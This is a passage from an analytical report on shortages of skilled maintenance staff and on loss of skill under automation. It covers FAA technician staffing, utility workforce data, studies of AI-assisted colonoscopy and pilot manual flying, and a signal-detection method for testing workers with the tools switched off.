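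FAA hired far fewer people than it lost in 2021, when it hired 107, and in 2022, so total staff fell. Hiring has since recovered relative to departures, and total staff passed 5,400 in 2025. Comparing that total with FAA's target of 5,300 fully certified technicians would hide a shortage, because the total includes trainees. Fewer than 4,900 technicians were certified, more than 400 short of the target, and FAA expects to reach it only in 2029.

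According to the plan, staff shortfalls have meanwhile lengthened restoration times and increased calls on second-level support, the specialists who help when local technicians cannot fix a fault. Some technicians are not certified on many of the systems in their own area, so equipment stays out of service until a certified technician is available. FAA cannot staff all shifts at 67 facilities, and its technicians worked an average of 115 hours of overtime in 2025. Repair records should show longer repairs and more outside help as capacity falls, but the plan gives no figures for either, so it is impossible to check how long after the hiring dip they appeared.

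More than 9,300 people responded to the FAA's vacancy notices in 2025, about 17 for every person it hired. Many may have been unsuitable, but a bottleneck in hiring or training seems a more likely problem than a lack of interest in the job. The federal job cuts of 2025 are not an obvious cause either, since the FAA dismissed no probationary technicians and technicians could not join the government's deferred resignation program.

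The recovery depends on a retirement forecast that may be too low. Over the past five years 1,207 technicians retired, and FAA expects 945 to retire over the next five. A drop is plausible if many of the oldest technicians have already left. But if retirements continued at the old rate, 262 more technicians would leave than forecast, and FAA would have about 5,040 certified technicians in 2030 instead of 5,303, unless it hired more. The agency has said it will hire more if losses exceed the forecast.

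About 20 percent of the technicians were already eligible to retire in September 2025. They are unevenly spread, with three or more at 89 of the 393 local support centres. A national average would hide a centre whose whole radar team is about to leave, so FAA intends to track which discipline and location each departure will affect. Collecting such data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. GAO found that FAA does not consistently use the data it collects on recruiting and training air traffic controllers, a separate group of staff.

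### Electric grids, nuclear plants and water

No other system has published figures as detailed as the FAA's. For grids and nuclear plants, the main international source is the International Energy Agency, which compares the number of workers near retirement with the number of young ones. It also surveyed more than 700 energy firms, trade unions and educators. The U.S. Department of Energy publishes a yearly count of jobs. The department's *President Trump's Energy Dominance Agenda is Delivering for American Energy Workers* (2026) gives the main gains, and MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew* gives a fuller account that includes the losses.

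The American Water Works Association, the main trade body for water, bases its annual report on a survey of people in the industry. Water News Network's *We Need To Attract, Develop and Sustain Skilled Water Professionals* (2026) quotes the report's workforce figures. GAO's *Water and Wastewater Workforce* (2018) is older but uses official projections of how many operators employers will have to replace.

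| System | Place and period | Figure | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | World, 2025 report | 1.4 workers near retirement for each young entrant | Employment data | IEA |
| Grid | US, 2025 | 17,900 more jobs (2%) | Survey of about 42,000 workplaces, plus official data | U.S. Department of Energy |
| Nuclear | World, 2025 report | 1.7 workers near retirement for each young entrant | Employment data | IEA |
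| Nuclear | US, 2025 | 2,300 more jobs (4%) | Same US survey | U.S. Department of Energy |
| Water | US, 2026 report | 21% able to retire within five years; 9% of posts vacant | Industry report based on a voluntary survey | Water News Network |
| Water operators | US, 2016–2026 | 8.2% need replacing each year | Official projection | GAO |
| Air traffic equipment | US, September 2025 | 20% already able to retire | Personnel records | FAA |

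The IEA's ratios make sense only next to the average for the whole economy, which is 1.2. By that measure, grids look slightly worse than other work and nuclear plants clearly worse. The agency also reports that advanced economies have 2.4 energy workers near retirement for every one under 25. However, rich countries have older workforces in most industries, and many technicians enter a trade after 25. The ratio is therefore a weaker guide to whether a workforce will shrink, which depends on how many people join at any age, than to how old it is.

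The American job gains are also hard to interpret. New recruits are counted immediately, but until they can work alone they only take up some of the experienced staff's time. Total jobs can rise while capacity briefly falls, as comparing the FAA's total and certified staff suggests. The energy department's data do not separate people who will maintain existing reactors from those who will build or restart others.

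The water industry's figure of 21 percent within five years is not comparable with the FAA's figure of 20 percent already eligible, because it covers a longer period. The survey behind it ran from 21 September to 31 October 2025 and had 2,171 respondents, all water professionals and two-thirds of them from utilities, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. Because the survey was voluntary, people worried about staffing may have been more likely to answer. Water Online (2026) reports a US Environmental Protection Agency claim that about a third of the water workforce is nearing retirement age. Without a definition of "nearing" or a method, nobody could tell next year whether that share had risen.

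The projection of 8.2 percent a year for water operators is more useful because it counts people who leave the occupation for any reason and can be compared with the projection for all American jobs, which was 10.9 percent. It is also close to the 8.4 percent of its technicians that the FAA lost in 2025. For a utility without good records, a yearly loss of 8 percent from departures therefore seems a reasonable starting assumption, slightly below the 10 percent assumed for the forty-person utility. Fading skill would add to that loss.

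These figures allow a rough estimate of how long posts stay empty. In a stable workforce, the share of posts that are vacant equals the share that fall vacant each year multiplied by the average length of a vacancy in years. If 9 percent of water posts are vacant and about 8 percent fall vacant each year, the average vacancy lasts a little over a year. The true average is probably shorter, because the projection doesn't count vacancies left by people who move from one utility to another. A utility can calculate its own average more accurately from its records.

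Opinion surveys are a poorer guide. The ageing workforce was the water industry's third-biggest concern in 2023 and its ninth in 2026, according to Smart Cities Dive. Yet according to the same survey report, utilities were losing institutional knowledge as experienced operators retired without enough succession planning. A concern can drop in the rankings because others have grown or because the people who would have worried most about it have left.

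### Older causes of shortage, and AI

Most of this shortage is older than current AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted just under 200,000 jobs in American power generation in January 2000. The industry lost 28,000 over the next decade and another 13,000 by January 2025, partly because power plants had become more efficient. For the water industry, *National Association of Water Companies and Bluefield Research Detail Workforce Challenges* (2026) lists an ageing workforce, competition from other industries and limits on pay as challenges. It is based on interviews with 30 utilities and industry stakeholders in 18 states.

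Training has also lagged behind demand. The IEA reports that demand for workers in applied technical jobs, such as electricians and pipefitters, grew by 16 percent across the economy between 2015 and 2022, while the number of graduates from relevant vocational courses grew by 9 percent.

Energy companies are now competing with data centres, infrastructure projects and advanced manufacturers for many of the same electricians and repair workers, MyChesCo reports. In a survey published in January by the Associated General Contractors of America, 28 percent of construction firms expected hiring craft workers to become harder in 2026, and another 26 percent expected it to stay difficult, according to EnergyNow (2026). AI accounts for much of the new demand for data centres, so its clearest effect on maintenance staffing so far may be to bid skilled workers away from utilities.

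An employer can tell these causes from AI replacing trainees by comparing how many posts it advertises, how long they take to fill and how many people apply for each. Ageing, low pay and rival employers leave posts open for longer, with few applicants for each. An employer that replaces trainees with AI advertises fewer posts and fills them faster, because more people compete for each one. This second pattern is more dangerous for maintenance capacity because managers are bothered by long vacancies but not by posts that no longer exist. A budget freeze produces the same pattern, so the employer would also need to check whether it cut trainee posts mainly in the work that AI had taken over.

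Outside maintenance, there is some evidence that AI reduces junior employment. Allwork.Space (2025) reports that an October 2025 study by Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found that AI-driven cuts fall disproportionately on junior positions. Economists dispute how far AI is responsible for the weak job market for young workers. Generative AI spread at about the same time as interest rates rose and firms that had hired heavily after the pandemic cut back. Junior posts are also usually the first to go in a downturn, because it is cheaper to stop recruiting than to dismiss experienced staff.

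Separating the effect of AI from that of a downturn requires comparing junior with senior staff, and work that AI can do with work that it cannot. If junior jobs fell by 10 percent in occupations exposed to AI and by 7 percent in the rest, only the three-point difference could reasonably count as an effect of AI. Even that would be doubtful if the exposed occupations, such as programming, were also more sensitive to interest rates. If senior jobs in the exposed occupations held steady over the same period, the case that AI was the cause would be stronger, though a downturn could also affect junior jobs more than senior ones.

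Hands-on maintenance shows no sign yet of such a fall. The IEA finds that current uses of AI do not significantly reduce demand for technical workers in construction, operations and maintenance, whose jobs consist mostly of manual tasks that AI does badly. The number of new registered apprentices in American construction rose from 103,000 in 2024 to 112,000 in 2025, according to the energy department.

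Some young people may be moving towards the trades because of AI. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes Americans leaving office work for teaching, health care and the trades, and Allwork.Space quotes the head of a London college who has seen strong growth in interest in construction and plumbing. Under Kulveit and colleagues' idea of anticipatory disinvestment, young people would avoid any trade they expect AI to take over, but they apparently don't expect that of plumbing. These reports describe interest in the trades, however, and a construction apprentice may spend a career building data centres without ever repairing a water plant.

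The maintenance jobs most exposed to AI are done at a screen, such as planning outages, analysing ultrasonic inspection data, writing work packages, searching past faults for a diagnosis, and maintaining control software. A nuclear plant might employ only a few people in each of these jobs, so if it stopped hiring trainee analysts, its total staff would hardly change. The same plant could be short of pipefitters, with long vacancies and rising pay. Averaging the data for both groups would show an ordinary labour shortage and hide the fact that the plant had stopped hiring trainee analysts.

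Apprenticeship totals can mislead in the same way. Starts in England fell 31 percent, from 494,900 in 2016/17 to 340,000 in 2023/24, a decline that began years before generative AI. They then rose to 353,500 in 2024/25, according to official figures cited by SmarterArticles. But higher-level apprenticeships now make up about 40 percent of the total. Starts at intermediate level, where many school leavers begin, fell 7 percent from 2023/24, according to Learning and Work Institute's *Responding to the full year apprenticeships data release*, and 4,000 fewer people under 19 started an apprenticeship. A water company that wants to know whether it will have fitters in 2030 needs figures for starts in its own trades, at the level where fitters begin.

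The education company Pearson (2026) warned in September that new workers in trade, technical and service jobs risk becoming "AI-rich but experience-poor", because AI is changing the jobs while experienced people retire. Pearson combined labour-market data from the United States, Britain and China with surveys and interviews, and looked closely at pharmacy technicians and industrial machinery mechanics. The warning matches the mechanism that Bainbridge described, but Pearson's published numbers do not measure lost experience.

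*AI Outpaces Training, Leaving Workers Facing a 'Triple Capability Gap,' Pearson Says* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports on a survey that asked trainee machinery mechanics and other early-career workers about using AI. Most expected to use it at work, but fewer than half were even moderately confident that their training would prepare them to. The survey measured whether people feel ready to use AI tools. Finding out how well they could work without the tools would require a test, and confidence would be a poor substitute for one.

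Pearson also reports that 98.5 percent of American openings in these jobs, and 99 percent of British ones, come from replacing people who retire, change occupation or stop working. These figures alone don't establish that a wave of experts is retiring. The American figure covers 14.3 million openings a year across trade, technical and service work, including those left by people who change occupation. Any occupation that isn't growing will have close to 100 percent replacement openings, even if all its workers are 30 years old. Pearson also sells training and qualifications, which is another reason to want evidence on unaided skill before accepting the diagnosis.

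### What a headcount leaves out

A headcount depends on whom it includes. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026) counts 919,000 jobs in electric power generation in 2025. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show roughly 159,000 in the power generation industry at the start of that year. These figures don't conflict, because the bureau's covers one industry, while the department's also draws on businesses in fields such as construction and manufacturing that may do energy work.

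The definition of a qualifying worker quoted in the Building Performance Association's *Energy Efficiency Jobs in America* (2025) includes anyone at a qualifying firm who "spends some portion of their time" supporting the energy part of the business. An electrician who spends one day a month at a power station could count as much as one who has worked there for 20 years. Golding, Jeffress and Zhang found in *Renewable energy jobs surge, though data differ* that sources differ on the number and location of renewable energy jobs. Year-to-year changes in such a count may therefore be informative if the method stays the same, but the total is a poor guide to how many people could restore a plant.

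Another problem is that job titles don't always show who still does hands-on maintenance. The FAA's official title for its technicians also covers their supervisors. That is reasonable for payroll, and many supervisors could probably still repair a radar. But a technician who now spends the day checking an AI tool's output may also keep the old title.

Broad job codes hide rare specialities. The US tax agency lost 42 percent of its IT staff, a group that includes people who support laptops and run networks as well as those who can read the decades-old code behind the taxpayer files. If only 20 people could maintain that code, the departure of all 20 would barely change the total, while the 42 percent figure would overstate the damage to that ability if they all stayed. Measuring the capacity to maintain old software requires counting the people who can safely change each program.

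Counting by task avoids most of these errors. The next table is an invented example of a water plant with 12 qualified technicians.

| Critical task | Signed off to do it | Did it in the past two years without AI or a vendor | Of those, able to retire within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a pump motor | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Trace a fault in a control circuit | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Restart the plant by hand | 8 | 2 | 2 |
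| Reprogram the oldest controller | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The headcount is 12, and the sign-off records look healthy for everything except the oldest controller. But only two people have recently restarted the plant by hand, and both can retire within five years. The number of people qualified for a task is an upper limit on how many could do it, and the number who have done it recently is a lower limit, because a qualified person who has not done the task for years might still do it well. A utility should worry most when the two numbers are far apart, because its records then leave its real capacity uncertain.

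When only one or two people have a skill, the probability of losing all of them is more useful than an average. Suppose the two people who can restart the plant have just become eligible to retire and leave at the same rate as FAA's technicians, 51 percent within five years. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing both in that time is 26 percent. If they are friends who plan to retire together, it is closer to 51 percent. At the same rate, the chance of losing the one person who can reprogram the controller is 51 percent. Since a replacement takes four years to train, the utility would have to start training one within the first year to have someone ready by the end of the fifth.

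A plant can include a shared contractor crew on its list for ordinary faults, but not for emergencies that would affect the whole region, because all the crew's clients would call at once. For regional emergencies, a state or national body has to make the list and count each crew once, under its own name.

A manager at a small plant could list its critical tasks in an afternoon. Identifying who can do each one takes longer, because a work order usually records who attended and what they replaced, but rarely who worked out the cause. Technicians can fill some of the gaps from memory, but they have reasons to overstate their skills, and a manager who wants a good inspection has reason to believe them. For tasks that nobody has needed to do for years, such as a manual restart, there may be no records to check.

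## Testing people without the automation

Where records are missing, an employer can find out what people can still do by switching off the automation and having them do the task. Tests with the automation on are easier to arrange because people now work that way. At the Ringhals nuclear plant, every analyst who took the qualification test with the AI model passed, but such scores measure the combined performance of the person and the tool.

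Suppose technicians use vibration recordings to judge which pumps have a failing bearing. They find 50 percent of the faults on their own and 91 percent with diagnostic software. Over several years they lose half their trained skill, and would now find only 33 percent on their own. Meanwhile the supplier improves the software, so they find 92 percent with it. Managers who test only with the software on see a one-point gain. Without the upgrade the score would have been 87 percent, a drop small enough to blame on a harder set of recordings. These figures come from the scoring method described below and assume that the technicians always misjudge 5 percent of sound pumps as failing.

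Asking people how good they still are doesn't help much. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but they flew all five below the standard for a US airline transport pilot's certificate. By contrast, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77 percent of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, but their worry doesn't measure whether they have lost any.

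The main studies that did measure unaided performance tested doctors, pilots and programmers. None of them tested a maintenance technician or a plant operator.

### Colonoscopy in Poland, Norway and Japan

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

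*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. After that, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked with and without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

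With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. A hospital that compared only the days with and without AI would have concluded that the software added three percentage points. Both rates were lower than before the software arrived, although the difference on the AI days was small enough to be chance. An employer therefore needs to measure unaided performance before the tool comes into use. Jacob Sherson, who directs a centre for hybrid intelligence at Aarhus University, predicts in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight", which is likely wherever nobody has taken a baseline.

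Several things other than the AI could explain the Polish result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

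More of the patients in the second period were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but the patients' median age was three years lower, which should have reduced it. The fall in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex. However, the centres had no record of why more than a third of patients were examined.

Regression to the mean may also have contributed. The highest detection rate beforehand, 39.7 percent, fell by 12.1 points, and the second-highest rate also fell more than the two lowest. A centre that has an unusually good three months by chance will tend to have a lower rate in the next three, even if its doctors' skill has not changed.

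The fall may have been too fast to be an ordinary loss of skill, since people with 28 years of practice do not usually forget how to look for something within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, which describes a lapse of attention. In a later reply to letters in the same journal, they called the study hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, similarly finds that the evidence that relying on AI impairs doctors comes from single or weakly designed studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

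A larger trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no loss. In it, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, in a total of 5,013 examinations. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies. The Norwegian trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not comparable with the Polish ones.

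| Study | Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, in the same months as the AI work |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after the AI had gone |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after the AI had gone |

Pedersen and colleagues propose that the two results are compatible because the Polish doctors' attention slipped only while they were switching between working with and without the software, and would have recovered once it was gone. Their own experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it and so lost no skill. The trial also doesn't rule out a modest loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23 percent. The inexperienced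 doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss, and three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in that phase.

A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. It matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. Doctors who started with good detection rates improved in the rooms without AI, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that developers of the AI system were on the study team.

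Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that in the Japanese data doctors had also found about twice as many invasive cancers in the group without AI, 31 against 16. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the two groups of patients had probably differed in unmeasured ways.

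In all three studies, nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had, so a change in the detection rate can come from the doctors or from the patients. Maintenance data have the same weakness. If a crew reports fewer failing bearings this year, the crew may have got worse at finding them, or fewer bearings may be failing. Testing people on cases with known answers avoids this problem.

### Pilots in a simulator

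Simulators provide such cases, which is one reason pilots are the best-studied group. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying time, in a simulator at NASA. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing with different amounts of automation, while the researchers recorded every deviation from the assigned course, speed and altitude.

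The pilots' hand-flying held up reasonably well, although only two of the 16 sometimes practised with all the automation off. On the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot and 5 of 48 when flying entirely by hand, a difference that could easily be chance. During the aborted landing, they held their speed better with everything off. They missed 2 of 32 speed assignments when flying entirely by hand, and 12 of 32 when they steered by hand but still had the computer's guidance and automatic throttle.

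The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that hand-flying requires. All had been trained to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. When they had to do so without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments by an average of 4,686 feet. Their altitude errors had averaged 732 feet when they simply flew the arrival by hand. The researchers also disabled the cockpit's failure warnings without telling the pilots, then introduced three instrument faults, including a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong. The pilots often had trouble with mental tasks such as recognising the failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

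About every two minutes, an experimenter in the study asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on and 7 percent of the time when they flew by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Supervising a machine attentively may therefore preserve some of the skill. If so, technicians who check an AI's diagnosis before acting on it could also keep some of theirs.

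Casner and colleagues had no scores from before these pilots began to use automation, so the study shows which skills were weak but not how much they had declined. The results fit an older experiment they describe, in which researchers trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills survived, while their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the aircraft deteriorated.

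Test results also depend on the pass mark. Gillen's pilots fell short of a certification standard, while pilots in the NASA study had "mostly intact" flying skills by a looser standard, which counted only deviations of more than 10 knots or 300 feet. Both findings can be true of similar pilots. An employer who picks the pass mark after seeing the scores can report almost any result.

In the largest of these studies, *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. Recent flying practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Long-haul crews are a particular concern because they make only a few flights a month, and Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend giving them extra training or more frequent periods of short-haul work. The study compared different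 pilots at one time, so it cannot show that any pilot's skill had declined. It is still a good argument for recording when a technician last did a task unaided, since years of service may be a poor guide to current skill.

### Programmers and trainees

A test with the tool on also hides the fact that a trainee never learned a skill, which can happen. Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), ran a randomised trial for the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with an unfamiliar programming library. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. They then took a quiz on what they had learned. Lenharo reports that the AI group scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. The gap was especially wide on questions about diagnosing errors in the code.

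The trial covered a single short exercise, so it doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up with more practice. Gan and Gan note that the results also varied with how people used the assistant. But random assignment makes the trial a better test of cause than the colonoscopy studies. It suggests that maintenance employers should base trainees' advancement on what they can do unaided, because a trainee who completes every job with an AI tool may look competent a year before they are.

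How much of this carries over to plants is a matter of judgement. The analysts at Ringhals, like the doctors, look for rare defects with software's help. A technician tracing a fault in a control circuit is more like a pilot navigating without the computer, because both must picture something they cannot see. A manual restart combines the two kinds of skill that the NASA study separated. The operator will probably remember how to open a valve but may not remember which valve comes next.

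Ringhals could directly measure how well its analysts find flaws on their own by giving them a version of its qualification test with the software off. This would take fairly little effort, because the test already uses known flaws.

### Scoring a test with planted faults

The scoring method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people tell two kinds of case apart. Gan and Gan set out how to apply it to people who check work alongside an automated tool. For the bearing technicians, the steps would be:

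1. Choose the fault and decide what evidence the staff would still have if the tool failed. If an outage would also remove the live vibration readings, the test should not include them.
2. Collect cases that the technicians have not seen, with answers that someone else has established. Real faults are often too rare, so the testers plant some, for example by adding the signature of a worn bearing to recordings from pumps known to be sound.
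3. Have the technicians judge the cases without the tool. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases they call faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they call faulty.
4. Convert both rates to z-scores and subtract: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate). A z-score is the point on a standard normal curve that has the given share of the curve below it.
5. Repeat the test with the tool on, using fresh cases of the same difficulty.
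6. Score the tool alone on the same cases.

The result, *d′*, is called the sensitivity index. It is zero for someone who guesses and rises as people get better at separating faulty cases from sound ones.

| Test | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *d′* squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 50% | 5% | 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645 | 2.71 |
| With the tool | 91.1% | 5% | 1.348 − (−1.645) = 2.993 | 8.96 |

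The squares are the units of skill in Gan and Gan's model, where independent evidence from the staff and the tool adds up. The tool therefore contributes 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25. Untrained people have a skill of 0.25 in the model, so training accounts for 2.46 of the technicians' 2.71.

The figures at the start of this section follow from these numbers. Losing half of the trained skill leaves 0.25 + 1.23 = 1.48, a *d′* of 1.22, and a hit rate of 33 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Adding the tool's 6.25 raises the hit rate to 87 percent, and adding 8 from an upgraded tool instead raises it to 92 percent.

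A test has to count false alarms, or a technician who condemned every pump would get a perfect score. False alarms also explain why two people with the same ability can find very different shares of the faults. A cautious technician who flags 20 percent of sound pumps and finds 79 percent of the faults has the same *d′* as one who flags 5 percent of them and finds half the faults. They differ in how readily they raise an alarm, which a manager can change with an instruction, whereas raising *d′* takes practice.

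By the same arithmetic, technicians would need a *d′* of 2.926 to find 90 percent of faults at a 5 percent false alarm rate. The square of that is 8.56, more than three times the square of their current *d′*, which is 2.71.

The formula for *d′* assumes that the evidence varies as much among faulty cases as among sound ones. Testers can check this by asking technicians how sure they are of each answer, which gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at several levels of confidence. If *d′* changes steadily from one level to the next, they need a different index. They should also avoid cases so easy that people score 100 percent, since a rate of 100 percent has no finite z-score.

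Planted faults test people only on faults that somebody thought of, so they could not have included Fogbank's missing impurity. The right test cases also depend on why the tool might fail. If it fails because the plant has installed pumps that are new to the software, the staff will face unfamiliar pumps too, and a test on the old ones will overstate the staff's ability.

A *d′* score does not cover repairs or manual restarts. To test these, the testers would have to use a training rig, a spare pump or a quiet day at the plant, and record how long people took, which steps they missed and whether they needed help.

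### How many cases it takes

A test of this kind is less precise than it looks. The standard error of *d′*, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance from one set of cases to another, is roughly the square root of

*H*(1 − *H*) / (*n*₁ φ(*z*ₕ)²) + *F*(1 − *F*) / (*n*₂ φ(*z*ꜰ)²)

where *H* and *F* are the hit and false-alarm rates, *z*ₕ and *z*ꜰ are their z-scores, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of faulty and sound cases, and φ is the height of the normal curve. With 50 percent hits, 5 percent false alarms and 100 cases of each kind, the two terms are 0.016 and 0.045, so the standard error is about 0.25.

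If technicians who stop diagnosing lose 15 percent of their trained skill in a year, the rate that Gan and Gan assume for each period of their model, *d′* falls from 1.645 to 1.53 and the hit rate from 50 to 45 percent. The fall of 0.12 in *d′* is less than half the standard error of a single test, and comparing two tests adds the error of both. A technician who scored worse this year than last may simply have had a harder set of recordings.

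Testing more people and waiting longer both make the decline easier to detect. The next table shows how long an employer would have to wait, at that rate of loss, for an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. Each technician judges 100 faulty and 100 sound cases at the start and again at the end.

| Technicians tested | Years until the loss would probably show | Hit rate by then |
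|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 17% |
| 4 | 5 | 31% |
| 12 | 3 | 37% |
| 70 | 1 | 45% |

A plant with four technicians would thus detect the loss after they had lost more than half of their trained skill. If 70 technicians from many similar plants took the same test, the group's decline would show within a year. If the true loss were 5 percent a year instead of 15, detecting it in one year would take about 660 technicians. But like pooled records of manual restorations, the group's result would not show which plants had lost the skill.

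The easiest improvement is to add sound cases. At a low false-alarm rate, they account for most of the uncertainty, because the estimate depends on about five false alarms in 100 sound cases. Increasing the number of sound cases from 100 to 400 reduces the standard error from 0.25 to 0.16, so 31 technicians could be enough instead of 70. Almost any recording from a healthy pump will do, but judging 500 recordings takes a technician much longer than judging 200.

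Tests given in different years must be equally hard. An employer could collect all the cases at the start and divide them at random between the years, so that any difference in difficulty would be due to chance. Reusing the same cases would reward people for remembering them. Frequent testing also gives people some practice, so a technician who diagnoses 200 recordings every year may lose less skill than colleagues who never take the test.

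Analysts can also use repeated scores to estimate the retention rate that planners lack. They fit a linear model that predicts each person's trained skill from the previous score and the practice and training recorded between the two tests. The weight on the previous score is the share of skill retained from one test to the next. If the tests are three years apart and the weight is 0.61, the yearly retention rate is the cube root of 0.61, about 0.85.

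Noise in the scores biases this weight downward, so skill appears to fade faster than it really does. Gan and Gan recommend splitting each test into two random halves and using the score on one half to correct for the noise in the other.

None of this proves that the tool caused a decline. The Polish study could not separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes that winter, and a utility that installs an AI tool during a reorganisation would have the same problem. Gan and Gan propose giving the tool to teams in a random order, so that some teams have had it for longer than others, and testing all of them throughout. A change that affected everyone, such as a new shift pattern, would also show up in the teams still waiting for the tool. Some teams, also chosen at random, could get extra practice to test whether it prevents the loss.

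### Lost skill, deference or a cold start

A poor result can also have causes other than lost skill, and they call for different remedies. Someone who trusts the tool too much may accept its wrong answers but still diagnose well alone. Someone who has been watching a screen for six hours may know how to run the plant by hand but not know what state it is in. Psychologists call knowledge of the current state "situation awareness", and Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose it as they move from taking part in a process to watching it.

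Three versions of the test can separate these problems.

| Problem | Alone, with time to study the case | Alone, taking over without warning | With the tool, when the tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Unfamiliarity with the plant's current state | Good | Poor | Good |
| Deference to the tool | Good | Good | Poor |

Real people may have more than one of these problems, in which case the pattern will be less tidy.

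To test for deference, testers plant errors in the tool's output as well as faults in the cases. Sánchez describes experiments in which people read medical images much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and a trial in which erroneous advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Deference can also show up in the ordinary scores. If the tool alone scores 6.25 and the technicians alone score 2.71, they should reach about 8.96 together. A joint score of only 6.5 would mean that the technicians were adding almost nothing, possibly because they were deferring to the tool or because they and the tool were relying on the same evidence. A tool that reports only "pass" or "fail" also gives them less to work with than one that reports a confidence level.

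Scoring the tool by itself can also reveal that it no longer works well on the current equipment. If its *d′* drops on recent cases, the staff may already be relying on it more than they should.

Testing the same people with and without a briefing measures the effect of a cold start. The briefing could reasonably last 15 to 30 minutes, the time Bainbridge's manual operators allowed before a shift. If it restores most of the score, the remedy may be a better handover or a clearer display, and retraining would waste money.

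Inattention is harder to catch because people concentrate in an exam. The Polish doctors might have done well in one while missing adenomas on ordinary days without AI. An employer can look for this by comparing exam scores with routine work, for instance by planting test recordings in the normal queue on days when the tool is off. A supervisor has to know which recordings are planted, so that nobody dismantles a healthy pump. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and schedule regular periods of work with the AI off.

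Which score to act on depends on how quickly operators would have to take over in an emergency. If a town's water tower holds two days of supply, its operators have time to get a briefing and check the manual, so their score with preparation is the relevant one. A grid control room that has to respond within minutes should use the score its operators get when they take over without warning.

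## Monitoring regimes already in use

A test of unaided performance is useful only if someone gives it regularly and has to act on a bad result. Rules have required this of American nuclear plants and airlines for decades, along with a minimum amount of practice for the people at the controls. Employers elsewhere have looser arrangements, most of which cover the people who operate a system and few of which cover the people who repair it.

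| Regime | What people measure | Who, and how often | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | Shifts worked, a written exam, an operating test | The plant; shifts each quarter, exam every two years, operating test yearly | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts; a pass | 40 supervised hours; extra training |
| US airline pilots | Takeoffs and landings | The airline, over any 90 days | Three of each | Three more under a check pilot |
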